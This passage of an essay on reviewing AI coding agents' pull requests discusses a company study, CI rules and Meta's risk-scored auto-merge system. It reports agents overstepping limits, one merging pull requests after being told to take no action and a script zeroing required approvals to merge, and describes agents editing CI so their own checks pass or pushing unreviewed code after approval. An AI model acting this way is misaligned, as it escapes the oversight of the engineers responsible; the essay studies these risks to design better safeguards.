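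The agents could also remove the rule. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. In another incident, Manji told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections that later agents were supposed to read, a technical mechanism fully enforced only three.

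This is one small company, and Manji both ran the system and wrote the study. Even so, the same thing could happen in open source, where some agents also work through people's own accounts. Manji proposes several changes, which the company hadn't yet tested:

- giving agents their own accounts
- requiring approval from a "code owner", a person the project lists as responsible for certain files, and listing only people
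- letting only people change the protection settings
- requiring someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it

The last of these covers changes made after approval. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets the requirements, which may be after the approver has moved on. *Where Accountability Lives* points out that new changes cancel the automatic merge only if they come from someone without write permission. An agent with write access could therefore add code that the approver never saw.

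GitHub can also cancel old approvals when new commits arrive. At Bashi AI it did so 106 times, on about a quarter of pull requests. In 29 of those cases, someone had only brought the branch up to date, and one engineer said re-approving the same change took almost no effort.

A second approval is worth more if the reviewer does something the agent hasn't done. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. They found little benefit in rechecking what CI had shown or in reading only the changed lines.

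### Matching review to risk

Reviewers can usually tell what kind of change they have before they know whether it is correct. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends spending the first minute or two deciding whether a change is narrow or complex, then choosing the depth of the review accordingly. It next recommends checking for anything that weakens CI, such as deleted tests or a lower test coverage threshold. The guide also suggests asking for a new test that fails on the old code, which shows that the test can detect the bug.

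Changes to CI need special attention because they can make their own checks pass, a problem Soualhi and Suleiman call circular verification. If an agent edits the job that runs the tests, that job may pass only because it no longer tests much. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring someone other than the author to review changes to CI and deployment files, and turning off automatic merging for those changes. GitHub can apply such rules by file path, without anyone having to judge the contributor.

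Projects don't seem to consistently give agents' riskier changes more review. Soualhi and Suleiman compared pull requests that changed both application code and deployment or CI files with similar ones that changed only application code. For human-written changes, the review rate barely differed (73.4% and 72.2%). For agentic changes, the mixed changes were reviewed more often in one dataset (53.1% versus 47.5%) and less often in the other (36.2% versus 52.5%). The second result comes from only 80 pairs and could be chance, but neither dataset shows the large increase in review that the added risk would justify.

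File paths are a crude guide to risk, since a one-line change to an ordinary file can break a payment system. Meta instead uses a model that estimates how likely each change is to cause a serious incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as random selection would catch. Focusing on peripheral developers was only 1.07 times as effective as random selection at finding merges without CI. The outcomes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much more a useful predictor can narrow the search.

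The system first excludes certain kinds of change, including any to open-source code. By default, a change written by a person then continues only if its risk score places it among the safest 5%, while changes from approved automated tasks need only be among the safest 50%. A language model then reads the code and sends it to a human reviewer if it finds any sign of risk or its confidence is too low. Automated changes that pass are merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

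The system had handled more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. Engineers reverted the changes it had reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. These figures are encouraging, but a system that selects the safest changes should have fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. A better test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

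*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with a fast lane for low-risk changes and stricter review for core components. The main danger it identifies is that a risky change might end up in the fast lane. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident and the risk score performs as in Meta's example. The 100 flagged changes would include six of the ten, leaving four among the other 900. A reviewer checking those 900 at random would read about 225 changes for each bad one. Random inspections can therefore show roughly how often the score fails, but they won't catch most of its failures.

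Contributors could also try to make a risky change look safe, for instance by splitting it into several small ones. And if newcomers' changes have failed more often in the past, a score trained on past incidents may depend partly on status, even if nobody intended it to. A project could check for this by comparing scores for similar changes from newcomers and regulars.

### Agents and expertise

The agent that produced a pull request is an uncertain basis for oversight rules, because differences between agents also reflect the people and projects that use each product. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged or closed without a recorded review stage, compared with 37.6% of Claude Code's.

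Rules based on the agent also depend on contributors labelling their changes honestly. At Bashi AI, only 229 of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents carried an explicit marker. If labelled changes wait longer for review, contributors have a reason to leave the label out, and the delay falls on those who disclose their use of AI.

Meta has a more useful version of this approach. It keeps a record for each set of instructions its agent uses for a particular job, such as removing dead code. To qualify for automatic merging, a set of instructions must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have few reversals or rejections. Because each record covers one kind of task, a good record with dead code doesn't count towards trusting the agent with code that handles passwords.

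Task expertise may best predict who will notice a silent fault, but reviewers can't easily see it in advance, and people's confidence is a poor substitute. Projects can make better use of expertise when choosing reviewers. In the invented project, an agent's change to Farid's module should go to Farid, even if Ben has more commits and Farid has no merge rights. Farid could approve the content and leave the merge to someone else.

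### What a combined rule would cost

Suppose a project had the same 6,337 self-merges and adopted three rules:

1. Every merge needs a passing result from a specific, named check. This would have stopped the 1,130 merges without CI, along with any where that check had failed.
2. A second person must approve changes that mix application code with deployment or CI files. Soualhi and Suleiman found that these made up about 4.5% of agentic pull requests, which would be about 285 merges here.
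3. Somebody reads a random 5% of the rest, or about 300 merges.

The first rule specifies the required check because a pull request's overall status can be misleading. At Bashi AI, a script once relied on the overall status and merged four changes that hadn't passed the required check.

Under these rules, people would read about 590 merges, rather than the 5,319 from all peripheral developers. The number would be somewhat higher in practice, because the 4.5% leaves out changes that touch only deployment or CI files, and a sensible project would add other sensitive areas such as login code. Reading all 5,319 carefully would presumably find more faults, but few projects have enough people to do it.

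A founder and a newcomer who changed the same CI file would both need someone else's approval. The project would still have to decide whose approval counts, and a record of good reviews, like Chloe's, is a sensible reason to choose someone.
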